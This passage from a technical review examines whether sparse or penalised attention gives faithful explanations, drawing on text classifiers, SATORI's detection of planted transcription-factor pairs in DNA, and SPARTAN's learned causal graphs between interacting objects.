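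Either the signs or the sentence must be wrong. If the signs are right, sparse attention makes the network's decisions depend on fewer words, which is part of what its advocates hope for. If the sentence is right, sparsity spreads importance over more words, and the signs may have flipped because the calculation used a quantity that falls as attention gets sparser, such as 1 − λ. The first table slightly favours the signs, because the hidden states became a little less mixed under sparsemax in five of the six comparisons, and less mixing should concentrate word importance if it has any effect.

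Entropy could be high throughout under either reading, because a correlation measures how steadily two quantities change together, but not how much they change. If entropy fell from 0.90 to 0.87 in equal steps as λ rose in equal steps, the correlation would be −1, but importance would still be spread over most of the text. So the conflict doesn't affect the finding that importance is widely spread, the mixing in hidden states, or the comparison of attention with importance. But it leaves the claim that sparsity *increases* the spread unsupported.

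### Does attention agree less with importance?

The third finding, that attention agrees less with word importance as it gets sparser, does not hold in general. Meister and colleagues saw the correlation fall on IMDb as they raised λ. When they measured importance by gradients, the correlation for the transformers was lower with sparsemax than with softmax on all three tasks. For the BiLSTMs, the same measure fell on IMDb, barely changed on 20 Newsgroups and rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST. With leave-one-out scores, the correlation fell in three comparisons and rose in three. Across both measures, it fell in seven of the twelve comparisons.

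Some of the fall may come from the statistic. Meister and colleagues used Kendall's τ-b, which allows for ties, and sparse attention produces many ties because most of its weights are exactly zero. Suppose attention gives four words the weights 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, and their importance decreases in the same order. Five of the six pairs are ranked correctly and one is tied, so τ-b is 0.91. The maximum is much lower when there are more zeros. In a 200-word review with 13 non-zero weights, τ-b cannot exceed 0.36 unless the importance scores also have ties, even if those 13 words are the most important ones and in the right order. The BiLSTM's 0.31 on IMDb could be close to the best possible score for attention that sparse. Raising λ lowers this maximum, so the correlation can fall even when the remaining weights are on the right words.

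Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, also object to Kendall's τ, but because it counts every pair of words equally, so the order of the many unimportant words adds a lot of noise. They used Pearson correlation instead, which depends mostly on the large weights. A repeat of the 2021 test could use Pearson correlation too, or count how many of the ten most important words receive any weight.

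Ties also help explain why the BiLSTMs' attention agreed almost perfectly with the importance of *hidden states* under sparsemax. A hidden state with zero weight contributes nothing through attention, so its importance is also zero, and both rankings have ties in the same places. The near-perfect agreement confirms that sparse attention identifies the vectors the classifier uses. For the transformers, even this agreement holds only when importance is measured with gradients. When Meister and colleagues instead removed hidden states one at a time, the correlation with attention was at most 0.25.

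### Where could the information go?

Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention fails to pick out a few important words because the network moves information between hidden states. A word that attention skips, like "not" in the earlier "not good" example, could still affect the prediction through another word's hidden state. Attention would give weight to fewer words, but the prediction would still depend on as many as before.

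Their evidence comes from networks that they trained to attend differently from an original network, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done. When they kept the original BiLSTM's other parameters fixed, accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they let the whole network retrain, accuracy stayed at 0.90, although attention had moved just as far from the original. The retrained network had presumably moved the useful information to the positions it now attended to. (The paper's appendix credits the network with fixed parameters with this shift, apparently by mistake, since its hidden states could not change.)

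These networks show that information can move when training rewards unusual attention, but not that it moves when training makes attention sparse. Meister and colleagues also suggest that sparsity may encourage more mixing in hidden states, but the entropies they measured mostly went down slightly. Those averages don't refute the idea, because they appear to include all the hidden states, and sparsemax gives most of them zero weight. The explanation is still a conjecture. A direct test would measure how many words influence the hidden states that attention selects, and whether that number rises with λ.

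### Guessing a prediction from a few words

A year earlier, Treviso and Martins had reached a more favourable view of sparse attention, as a footnote in the preprint of the 2021 paper acknowledges. Besides running tests with human readers, they trained a simple program that ignores word order to guess a classifier's prediction from the words the classifier attended to most. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses when the program was given a fixed number of words chosen by attention or by gradients.

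| Task (words shown) | Gradients | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (5) | 79.4 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| IMDb (10) | 86.3 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| AG News (10) | 96.5 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 95.9 |
| Yelp (10) | 70.5 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Textual entailment (4) | 76.7 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 82.9 |

Sparsemax did better than softmax on four of the five tasks. Its biggest lead was in textual entailment, where the program also saw one of the two sentences in full and could match the classifier about 74 per cent of the time from that sentence alone. The match rates come from different classifiers, so the program's accuracy on the true labels is a fairer comparison. On that measure, sparsemax was ahead on entailment (74.8 per cent against 71.0) and slightly ahead on IMDb and Yelp, but behind on SST and AG News.

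These results are compatible with those of Meister and colleagues, because a word can reveal a review's sentiment even if the classifier didn't rely on it. Treviso and Martins also consider sparse attention more faithful "by construction", but hidden states can mix information from different words, which undermines that argument.

The comparison is also evidence against using gradients to measure importance. On every task, the words with the highest gradient scores conveyed the prediction less well than the words with the most attention, by about 10 points on Yelp. Treviso and Martins infer that the words whose small changes affect the output most aren't necessarily the most informative. If so, the limits of gradients as a measure may partly explain why they agree only weakly with attention.

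### Keeping hidden states close to their words

If mixed hidden states are the obstacle, designers can constrain those instead of the attention weights. Mohankumar and colleagues observed that an LSTM's hidden states tend to point in similar directions. They measured this with *conicity*, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all of them. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

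Attention weights can explain a prediction only if changing them makes a difference to the output. For example, the hidden states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a conicity of 0.995. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is nearly the same. The hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a conicity of 0.71, and swapping the same weights changes the output from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

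Conicity in ordinary LSTMs ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. Adding λ times the conicity to the training loss reduced it by 71 to 93 per cent. Accuracy on IMDb fell from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent, and the largest loss was on questions about CNN articles, from 63.1 to 58.2. Attention then agreed better with gradients on most tasks, but not on entailment:

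| Task | Pearson correlation, ordinary LSTM | Pearson correlation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| SST | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Textual entailment | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The share of attention on punctuation also fell, from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent on Yelp reviews. In another test, Mohankumar and colleagues searched for a small set of words sufficient for an accurate prediction. On IMDb, these words received 47 per cent of the attention in the ordinary network and 76 per cent in the penalised one. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two networks' heatmaps and judged that the penalised network's explained predictions better in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Their preference is evidence of plausibility, while the changes in gradients and word sets are evidence about faithfulness.

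The conicity penalty makes hidden states differ from *each other*, but it doesn't make each one represent its own word. A network could store every word's information one position to the right and still have low conicity. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, address this with a "tying" penalty on the squared distance between each hidden state hₜ and its word's embedding eₜ:

(δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

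where T is the number of words and δ sets the strength. Their classifier is linear, so its score for a text is the attention-weighted average of the scores that the individual hidden states would receive. If context has spread through a positive review until every hidden state scores 2, the text scores 2 under any attention weights. If "excellent" scores 4 and neutral words score 0, the weights matter a great deal. On AG News, tying lowered the average probability that the classifier derived from a single hidden state from 0.887 to 0.615, closer to the undecided value of 0.5.

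Tying made predictions depend much more on attention. On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights lowered the F1 score by 13.4 points in the ordinary network and by 43.3 in the tied one. Without shuffling, tying lowered F1 only slightly, from 88.3 to 87.1. Attaching each word's embedding to its hidden state instead had almost no effect on how much predictions depended on attention, as shuffling lowered F1 by 14.0 points. Tutek and Šnajder also tried adding the embedding to the hidden state, which made hidden states about as informative about their own words as tying did (an estimated mutual information of 5.0 against 5.2, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary network), but the other results resembled those from attaching the embedding. It seems that preserving the word isn't enough, and that training also has to limit what the hidden state takes from other words.

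*TIDE* (2026), a newer design, gives every layer of a language model direct access to each token's identity. This is meant to improve the handling of rare tokens and keep different tokens' representations distinct. If large models behave like the IMDb classifier, such access alone will not make attention a better guide to the words that matter.

The benefit of tying also shrinks as networks get deeper. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary:

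| LSTM layers | F1 points lost on IMDb after shuffling, ordinary | F1 points lost on IMDb after shuffling, tied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 41.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 21.3 |

A large loss shows that the prediction depends on the weights, but the weights may still be on unhelpful words. Tutek and Šnajder say their method is not foolproof and recommend testing it on texts where people have marked the relevant words. Both their study and that of Mohankumar and colleagues used softmax, so neither shows whether sparse attention would identify important words once each hidden state stays close to its own word.

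### Evidence from newer models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test by Meister and colleagues on a modern transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the survey from November 2026, cites two studies of training for sparse attention. Lei and colleagues study objects in physical scenes, and Draye and colleagues study circuits, so neither study measures which words matter.

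The closest recent study, *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025), also uses BiLSTMs. It added an entropy penalty and compared attention with the words that people had highlighted as reasons for a label in restaurant reviews, social media posts labelled for hate speech, and sentence pairs for entailment. A mild penalty improved the match slightly, but a stronger one removed words that belonged in the explanation. In one entailment pair, the first sentence described two children on a rug "with some wooden bricks" and the second said that two children are on a rug. At λ = 0.06, attention shrank to "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second, and F1 across the entailment task dropped from 0.815 to about 0.793.

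Depth affected how closely attention matched the highlights more than the penalty did. Going from one LSTM layer to three or five made the match worse, whatever the penalty, even though classification improved. Nguyen and colleagues also tried models similar to BERT and thought they were unlikely to find a single layer or head whose attention people would accept as an explanation. They measured only plausibility, but the effect of depth fits what Tutek and Šnajder found when they shuffled attention.

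Results from image models are more encouraging for sparsity. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.39 between the sparsity of attention heads and a faithfulness score based on adding and removing parts of an image. Explanations built from the sparsest quarter of heads also score better than those built from all of them. But these heads became sparse in ordinary training, perhaps because their task needs only a few patches of the image, so forcing the other heads to be sparse would not necessarily make them equally informative.

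A new test should also use measures other than raw attention weights. *Contribution Weights* (2026) compared several attention-based measures by removing the highest-ranked tokens or keeping only those, and found raw attention the least faithful. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector improved faithfulness, and also accounting for the vector's direction improved it most. A sparse model might score worse by its raw weights than by these measures, or the reverse.

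The softmax model used for comparison would need as much training as the sparse one. Otherwise, a researcher could easily credit sparsity with an improvement that came from extra training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which removes weights rather than attention edges from a vision transformer, fine-tuning the network without removing any weights raised its explanations' advantage over random maps from 0.20 to 0.32 on one faithfulness test.

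## Does an entropy penalty help find interactions planted in DNA?

Cells switch genes on and off using transcription factors, proteins that bind to DNA at short sequence patterns called motifs. Many of these proteins act together. For example, GATA1 and TAL1 bind as a pair where their motifs lie seven to nine base pairs (letters of DNA) apart, while other pairs can bind with looser spacing (Li, Han and Glass, 2024, *TIANA*). Biologists want to know which factors cooperate, but 700 motifs allow about 245,000 pairs, too many to test in a laboratory.

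A neural network that predicts a property of a stretch of DNA, such as whether proteins can access it in a given type of cell, may have to learn some of these combinations. If the network has an attention layer, the attention matrix is an obvious place to look for them. Experimenters can also plant pairs of motifs in artificial DNA and count how many of the pairs a method finds, which is much harder to do with film reviews.

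### From attention weights to pairs of proteins

Ullah and Ben-Hur (2021), in *A self-attention model for inferring cooperativity between regulatory features*, introduced a method called SATORI that turns attention matrices into a list of cooperating factors. It works in six steps:

1. Convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors, slide along the DNA. The network then keeps only the strongest response in each window of about six base pairs, which shortens the sequence.
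2. A self-attention layer computes weights between the remaining positions. For each pair of positions, SATORI takes the largest weight from any head.
3. SATORI looks up which filters were active at the two positions and assigns the weight to that pair of filters. If filter 12 is active at position 20, filter 31 is active at position 23, and two heads give this edge weights of 0.04 and 0.22, the filter pair gets 0.22.
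4. It collects these weights over many test sequences and discards any pair whose largest weight is below a threshold, normally 0.10.
5. A Mann–Whitney U test checks whether the pair's weights tend to be larger than in background sequences. The background is the negative class if there is one, and otherwise shuffled DNA with motifs inserted at random.
6. A program called TomTom matches each filter to a database of known motifs, which turns pairs of filters into pairs of transcription factors.

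Ullah and Ben-Hur lowered the threshold to 0.08 for human promoters (the stretches of DNA where genes begin to be read) to make the method more sensitive.

The test on artificial DNA was easy. The positive sequences contained motifs for two factors, SIX5 and ELF1, and the negative ones contained only one of the two. The network classified every test sequence correctly, and all the significant interactions involved SIX5 and ELF1. On human promoters, SATORI reported 123 pairs, nine of which are listed in HIPPIE, a database of proteins known to bind to each other. That is far better than chance. HIPPIE lists 56 pairs among the 150 factors compared, and 123 random pairs would be expected to include fewer than one of them. The other 114 pairs could be discoveries or mistakes, since factors can cooperate without binding to each other. For the plant *Arabidopsis*, SATORI reported 687 pairs, and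 there was no database to check them against.

### Planting up to eighty pairs

Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, made the artificial test much harder and added an entropy penalty to the training loss. They call the new version SATORI 2.0. Each of their datasets has 60,000 random sequences of 300 base pairs, half positive and half negative:

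| Dataset | Transcription factors | Planted pairs | Possible pairs | Share planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-40 | 20 | 40 | 190 | 21% |
| Data-60 | 25 | 60 | 300 | 20% |
| Data-80 | 30 | 80 | 435 | 18% |

Each positive sequence contains three of the planted pairs, and the two motifs in a pair are 8 to 15 base pairs apart. Each negative sequence contains one to three motifs from the same pool, at least 40 base pairs apart. Real binding sites vary, so the researchers drew each copy of a motif from a table of letter frequencies instead of repeating one fixed string.

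They trained two networks, each with and without the penalty. In the basic network, attention feeds a simple classifier. The deep network has another block of convolutional layers after the attention layer. For each dataset size, they generated three datasets and trained each network three times on each one. They kept the run that classified validation data best and averaged the results over the three datasets.

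The penalty raised precision, the share of reported pairs that were planted. In most cases it also raised recall, the share of planted pairs that SATORI reported. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose too. Classification accuracy stayed about the same, with small losses in some cases. All the scores fell as the number of planted pairs grew.

### Why two groups of weights help

With the penalty, the attention weights split into two groups, one near zero and one well above it. Jabeen and Ben-Hur say this makes a cutoff "trivial" to choose. They had also replaced the fixed threshold of 0.10 with the average attention weight, a rule that benefits from the split.

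A sequence of 300 base pairs shortened by a factor of four has 75 positions. Each softmax row adds up to one, so with a single head the average weight is 1/75, or 0.0133, whatever the network has learned. (With h heads, taking the largest weight at each entry raises the average to something between 1/75 and h/75.) Suppose an unpenalised row gives 0.06 to one motif and spreads the rest over the other 74 positions. Those positions average 0.0127, so any of them that exceeds that average by 5 per cent passes the cutoff. Suppose a penalised row instead gives 0.45 to each of two motifs and spreads the remaining 0.10 over the other 73 positions. Those positions average 0.0014, and one of them would need almost ten times that weight to pass.

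The cutoff hardly moves, but far fewer irrelevant weights lie close to it, which fits the gain in precision. It also means that part of the gain may come from the crude cutoff, because a better-chosen one might have improved some of the unpenalised maps. A fair comparison would tune the cutoff separately for each network on the spare dataset the researchers used to choose settings.

### How many of the planted pairs does it find?

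Jabeen and Ben-Hur conclude that attention can "effectively and accurately" discover regulatory interactions. In a side experiment on Data-60, however, the basic network's F1 was 0.33, and adding a recurrent layer before attention raised it only to 0.36. The article does not specify whether these runs used the penalty. Very different lists of pairs would all give an F1 of 0.33:

| Pairs reported | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
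|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The last row lists every possible pair among the 25 factors, which requires no knowledge of how they interact. The first row would be very useful to a biologist, who could test all twelve pairs in the laboratory, even though it misses 48 others. Jabeen and Ben-Hur describe the penalised maps as high in precision, so the penalised networks probably produce lists closer to the first. F1 alone can't show this, and it is a poor guide for anyone who can run only a few experiments.

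Even modest precision would beat some related methods. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-Based Tabular Deep Learning* tested attention-based and graph-based networks on artificial tabular data with known interactions and found that they recovered the right edges at close to the rate expected by chance.

The basic network's F1 had a puzzlingly small reported standard deviation of 0.0004 across ten runs with different random seeds. With 60 planted pairs and an F1 of 0.33, replacing one wrong pair with a right one changes F1 by at least 0.005, so all ten networks would have had to find almost exactly the same number of correct pairs. If 0.0004 is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.02. The 0.004 reported for the network with the recurrent layer would then mean a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the improvement in F1 from 0.33 to 0.36 could be noise.

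### Could a network succeed without learning the pairs?

Every positive sequence contains six planted motifs, and no negative sequence contains more than three. A network could therefore do well without learning which motifs are partners, either by counting motifs or by checking whether any two lie close together, since motifs in negative sequences are at least 40 base pairs apart. Negative sequences with six motifs, placed close together but with the wrong partners, would have ruled out both strategies.

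An earlier and much smaller test was stricter, because counting motifs was not enough to classify a sequence. In *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018) planted one or two copies of the ELF1 motif, the SIX5 motif or both, and labelled a sequence positive only if it had both. A sequence with two ELF1 motifs was therefore negative, even though it had as many motifs as a positive sequence with one of each.

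The attention map that Jabeen and Ben-Hur print for a correctly classified positive sequence is consistent with a shortcut. It has vertical stripes at the planted motifs, which means positions all along the sequence attend to them. The penalty makes the stripes clearer. A stripe shows that a position matters to the network, but it doesn't identify the motif's partner, because random DNA also attends to the motif. If all six motifs in a sequence attend to one another, SATORI assigns large weights to all 15 pairs, although the researchers chose only three of them as interactions. The comparison with the negative class then has to distinguish those three pairs from the other 12.

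SATORI may recover some partners from a network that never learned them because partners appear together far more often than other motifs do. In Data-60, each planted pair occurs in about 1,500 of the 30,000 positive sequences, always within 15 base pairs, while other motifs land that close only by chance. Counting which known motifs occur near each other might recover most of the planted pairs without any neural network. Jabeen and Ben-Hur compare SATORI only with other ways of reading a trained network, so their results don't show how much the attention weights add beyond such a count.

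A high score would therefore show that the attention map, combined with the rest of SATORI's procedure, correctly describes the simulated data, but not how the model works. For example, if a network just counts motifs, a faithful explanation of it would include no motif pairs.

### Two other ways of reading the same networks

Jabeen and Ben-Hur also scored pairs by attention attribution, which estimates how much each attention weight contributed to the prediction. The method scales the attention weights up from zero in 20 steps, averages the gradient of the output with respect to each weight over those steps, and multiplies the average by the weight, so a large weight with no effect on the output gets a low score.

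On the artificial data, attribution and raw attention recovered the planted pairs about equally well and produced very similar matrices. The penalty improved both methods. In these networks, large attention weights therefore tend to affect the output, which is some evidence that the attention maps are faithful. This evidence is limited because the attribution score includes the attention weight as a factor, so the two tend to be similar.

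The other comparison was with Deep Feature Interaction Maps (DFIM), which Greenside and colleagues developed. DFIM disables one motif and measures how much the importance of another changes. If TAL1 has an importance of 0.8 in the original sequence and 0.3 after GATA1 is disabled, the interaction score is 0.5. This measures a change in the network's behaviour and doesn't use attention.

With the penalty, SATORI found the planted pairs more accurately than DFIM, but DFIM may still describe the network at least as well. Suppose a network's confidence rises with the number of motifs and reaches its maximum at four. Disabling one motif would then change the importance of all the others, whether or not they were planted as its partners. DFIM would report many pairs that nobody planted, which would lower its precision even though the report accurately described the network.

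Ullah and Ben-Hur had found closer agreement on real data, where they scored the same networks with both methods. SATORI detected 14 of the 15 strongest DFIM pairs in human promoters and all 15 in *Arabidopsis*. So the strongest interactions in the networks' behaviour mostly appear in their attention. The comparison provides little evidence about SATORI's other pairs, which make up most of its lists.

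SATORI is also much faster. In the deep network, reading raw attention took about a fifth as long as attribution and less than a hundredth as long as DFIM. DFIM was too slow to run on the deep networks for two of the three real datasets.

### Deeper networks, less readable attention

The deep network classified the artificial sequences better than the basic one, but SATORI recovered slightly fewer planted pairs from it in all three datasets. This is probably because the later layers can combine motifs themselves, so the network depends less on attention. Tutek and Šnajder's text classifiers also depended less on attention when they had more layers.

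When Jabeen and Ben-Hur applied the penalty to the deep network, they also added a connection that carries the filters' output around the attention layer, because sparse attention might otherwise have hurt accuracy. Comparing the deep networks with and without the penalty therefore doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. With the bypass, the later layers receive every motif whether or not attention passes it on, and could detect nearby pairs on their own. The attention map could then become very sparse with almost no loss of accuracy because the predictions no longer depend on it. Comparing accuracy with attention frozen at equal weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for text, would show how much the predictions still depend on the map.

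The recurrent layer mixes information from different positions before attention. In the text classifiers, this mixing made the column labels unreliable. On Data-60, the layer raised the network's AUC (also called AUROC) from 0.88 to 0.96, but F1 for the planted pairs did not fall. Either the layer mixed information only between close neighbours, or F1 depends little on whether the column labels still describe what the network attends to.

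### Setting λ with the answers in hand

Jabeen and Ben-Hur tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 0.01 and chose the one that gave the best F1 for finding the planted pairs in a spare dataset. They then discarded that dataset and evaluated the chosen value on new ones, so they did not tune λ to the pairs they reported. But a biologist with real DNA has no list of correct pairs and cannot choose λ this way. Choosing it by prediction accuracy would tend to favour a weak penalty or none, since the penalty usually lowers accuracy on real data.

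The alternative is to reuse a value of λ from simulations. The risk may be modest, because values between 0.001 and 0.01 produced similar sparsity. But the effect of a given λ depends on the number of heads and the sequence length, because the penalty adds up the entropy of all the heads and longer sequences allow more entropy. With eight heads and 75 positions, perfectly even attention has a penalty of 34.5. At λ = 0.01, this adds 0.35 to the loss, which is half the loss of a classifier that always gives even odds. With 150 positions, it adds 0.40. Similar sparsity also does not guarantee similar precision, which depends on how closely real DNA resembles the simulation.

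### Putting names to the filters

SATORI names a pair of factors by matching each learned filter to a known motif, and some of its errors come from this step rather than from the attention weights. Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, found that filters often learn only parts of motifs when the network pools over small windows and uses ReLU, a function that sets negative responses to zero. Later layers, including attention, then assemble the whole motif. Filters matched whole motifs more often with larger windows or with an exponential function in place of ReLU. SATORI 2.0 uses ReLU and windows of at most four positions, so a strong attention edge could connect two halves of one binding site instead of two cooperating proteins.

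*Uncovering motif interactions from convolutional-attention networks for genomics*, an abstract from the same year, reports that reading attention one sequence at a time gave many false interactions in tests on artificial DNA, whatever the design of the network. It proposes comparing the activity of filters across sequences. Jabeen and Ben-Hur's later entropy penalty addresses the same problem by changing the attention weights instead.

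Li and colleagues' method, TIANA, avoids the matching step by loading known motifs into the filters and keeping them fixed. They tested it on stretches of DNA where both GATA1 and TAL1 bind. TIANA and SATORI both identified the pair as highly significant, but TIANA detected the two motifs at the known spacing of seven to nine base pairs in 68.1 per cent of the stretches, and SATORI in only 7.9 per cent. Earlier laboratory work had put the share at about three quarters. SATORI apparently identified the right pair without locating it correctly in most stretches, so a correct entry in its final list doesn't guarantee that the attention edges behind it join the right parts of the DNA.

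Jabeen and Ben-Hur also tried fixed filters, on artificial sequences of 1,500 base pairs with 80 planted pairs. SATORI recovered the pairs more accurately, but the networks classified the sequences less well because they could no longer adapt their filters. Some pairs are therefore missed even with the penalty because it is hard to identify what the learned filters detect, which no constraint on attention can fix.

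### Real DNA

The penalty reduced accuracy more on real DNA. The human data record whether each of 20,613 promoter sequences is accessible in 164 types of cells and tissues. The *Arabidopsis* data cover about 80,000 accessible stretches from across the genome, in 36 samples.

| Data | Network | AUC without penalty | AUC with penalty | Pairs found with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human promoters | Basic | 0.82 | 0.79 | More |
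| Human promoters | Deep | 0.84 | 0.81 | More |
| *Arabidopsis* | Basic | 0.82 | 0.77 | Mixed |
| *Arabidopsis* | Deep | 0.83 | 0.82 | Mixed |

For the basic *Arabidopsis* network, the chance of ranking a positive example below a negative one rose from 18 to 23 per cent. The increase was much smaller for the deep network, perhaps because of the bypass. In *Arabidopsis*, some networks yielded more pairs without the penalty. Jabeen and Ben-Hur think the larger dataset let SATORI find significant pairs even among noisy weights. Consistent with that explanation, the penalty greatly increased the number of pairs for most networks on a third dataset, which had only 4,327 enhancers (stretches of DNA that boost gene activity) as positive examples.

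None of these counts measures accuracy. On the artificial data the penalty helped by removing false pairs, whereas on human promoters it is supposed to have helped by adding pairs. Both can be true, since clearer weights make real differences easier to detect, but a less selective method would also report more pairs. The significance test only partly guards against this, because the background for the promoters and the accessible *Arabidopsis* DNA is shuffled sequence. A pair passes if the network attends to it more in real DNA than in shuffled DNA, and the two differ in many ways besides cooperation between proteins.

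Jabeen and Ben-Hur also counted how many of the reported human pairs appear in HIPPIE. The networks with fixed filters had the most matches, but they also reported the most pairs, and a longer list will contain more matches by chance. It would be more informative to compare the share of reported pairs found in HIPPIE with the share among random pairs of the same factors. Training on promoters with scrambled labels would also be more informative, because any pair that SATORI reports there must be false.

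Even a good match with known biology would not show that the network relies on those pairs. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* describes 37 analyses of two larger networks, scGPT and Geneformer, trained on gene activity in single cells. Simple measures of individual genes explained most of the apparent success in reading regulatory links from attention. The attention heads that agreed best with known gene regulation were also the most dispensable.

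## Does penalising attention edges recover which objects affect each other?

Two billiard balls on opposite sides of a table have no effect on each other. When they collide, each ball's next velocity depends on the other's, and afterwards they are independent again. A *local causal graph* records such dependencies at a single moment. It has an edge from one object to another if changing the first object now would change what the second does next. A *global* causal graph covers the whole game, so it links every pair of balls that could collide, which is usually all of them.

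A world model is a network that predicts an environment's next state from its current one. Lei and colleagues built theirs, SPARTAN, as a transformer with one element per object, so its attention matrices have the form of a local causal graph that changes from moment to moment. A physics simulator records which objects interact, so researchers can check the graph at every time step, whereas the DNA experiments checked only a combined list of pairs.

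### Why not just apply a threshold?

The thresholds that Lei and colleagues object to can fail when, for example, two balls collide. Suppose ball A is about to hit ball B while C and D roll elsewhere, and A's row of the attention matrix gives 0.50 to A itself, 0.25 to C, 0.15 to B and 0.10 to D. The prediction can still be right, because a large value vector for B can make up for its small weight, and a later layer can cancel C's contribution. A threshold of 0.2 keeps the false edge from C and drops the real one from B, while 0.12 keeps both. No threshold keeps B without C, because C has the larger weight.

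With the hard gates and loss target described earlier, SPARTAN can close the gate from C to A without losing accuracy once it stops using C. Closing the gate from B would make the network predict that A keeps rolling straight through the collision, so that gate should stay open. This reasoning holds only if the sparsest graph that still predicts well is the true one.

The weight λ, which here multiplies the prediction error, determines how much an influence has to matter for its edge to survive. Suppose an edge is open in a share p of time steps, and closing it would raise the error by e in each of them. Closing it would lower the sparsity penalty by p on average and raise the weighted error by λpe, so the edge survives if e is greater than 1/λ, however rarely it is open. For example, let λ = 20, and suppose a collision happens in 1 per cent of steps and closing its edge would raise the error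 by 0.5 in each. Closing the edge would lower the penalty by 0.01 but raise the weighted error by 0.1, so the edge stays. A global graph would have to keep the same edge open all the time. Closing it would then lower the penalty by 1 and still raise the weighted error by only 0.1, so the edge would be removed. Local graphs can therefore keep rare interactions, but they may lose weak ones, such as a slight pull between distant objects.

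### Why one layer's matrix is not enough

SPARTAN's penalty, as described earlier, counts paths through all the layers. For L layers with gate matrices A¹ to Aᴸ and the identity matrix I, the path matrix is

(Aᴸ + I) … (A¹ + I)

Suppose object i passes information to object k in the first layer, and k passes information to object j in the second. Neither layer has an edge from i to j, but the path matrix does (the columns are in the order i, k, j):

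| Receiving object | A¹ + I | A² + I | Path matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| k | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| j | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

In the second layer, j's row is (0, 1, 1), so j combines information from k and itself. Adding their rows from the first layer, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), gives (1, 1, 1). The first 1 comes from the route i → k → j.

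The order of the layers matters. If k passes information to j in the first layer and i passes information to k in the second, the information j receives from k contains nothing about i, so the path matrix has a zero for i in j's row.

The path penalty also discourages the network from relaying information through intermediate objects. If i and k both affect j, the network can open a direct gate from each to j, which creates two paths between different objects. Sending i's information through k also takes two gates but creates three paths. A penalty based only on the number of gates would be the same for both designs, although the direct one is easier to read.

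A zero in the path matrix means no content from one object reaches the other by any route. This is a much stronger guarantee than a zero in a text classifier's attention, because each hidden state there already contains information from other words.

### How close are the learned graphs to the true ones?

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN on two simulated environments and one set of real recordings. The first simulated environment, Interventional Pong, has a ball, two paddles and a score. The ball always influences the paddles because the simulator makes them follow it. The paddles influence the ball only when they hit it, and the ball influences the score only when it crosses the left or right boundary. The second, CREATE, is a two-dimensional physics simulator with three balls, a wall, a ladder that the balls climb and a cannon that fires them.

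The traffic recordings come from Waymo, a self-driving car company. A typical scene has about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines, and the model predicts the path of one vehicle. Nobody knows the true graph, so the researchers used people's judgements of which other vehicles mattered, and acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

SPARTAN was compared with a plain transformer, whose edges came from thresholding its attention, and with a network that learns one global graph. The graph error in the table is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges on which the learned and true graphs differ. The prediction errors use different scales, so they are comparable only within a column.

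| Model | Pong: graph error | Pong: prediction error | CREATE: graph error | CREATE: prediction error | Traffic: graph error | Traffic: prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 8.60 | 1.17 | 246.6 | 6.84 | 0.52 |
| Plain transformer | 6.37 | 8.83 | 6.29 | 265.5 | 10.6 | 0.51 |
| Global graph | 5.42 | 11.36 | 8.77 | 277.4 | – | – |

SPARTAN's graphs had 76 per cent fewer errors than the plain transformer's in Pong, 81 per cent fewer in CREATE and 35 per cent fewer in traffic, with about the same accuracy or better. The plain transformer's mistakes included an edge from the score to the ball. The plain transformer also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers gave it the threshold that brought its graphs closest to the true ones, and choosing that threshold requires knowing the true graphs.

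The table doesn't give the score of a graph with no edges, which might do well because few objects interact at most moments. In Pong, only the ball's two edges to the paddles are always active. If the graph error counts only edges between different objects, an empty graph would score a little over 2, much better than the plain transformer's 6.37. A high enough threshold would have emptied the plain transformer's graph too, so it is odd that its error is so high. Perhaps the error also counts other edges, such as those that mark a change in the dynamics, or the researchers tried only a limited range of thresholds. Without the empty graph's score, it is hard to tell how much of SPARTAN's advantage comes from finding real interactions and how much from leaving out false ones.

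### Removing objects that should not matter

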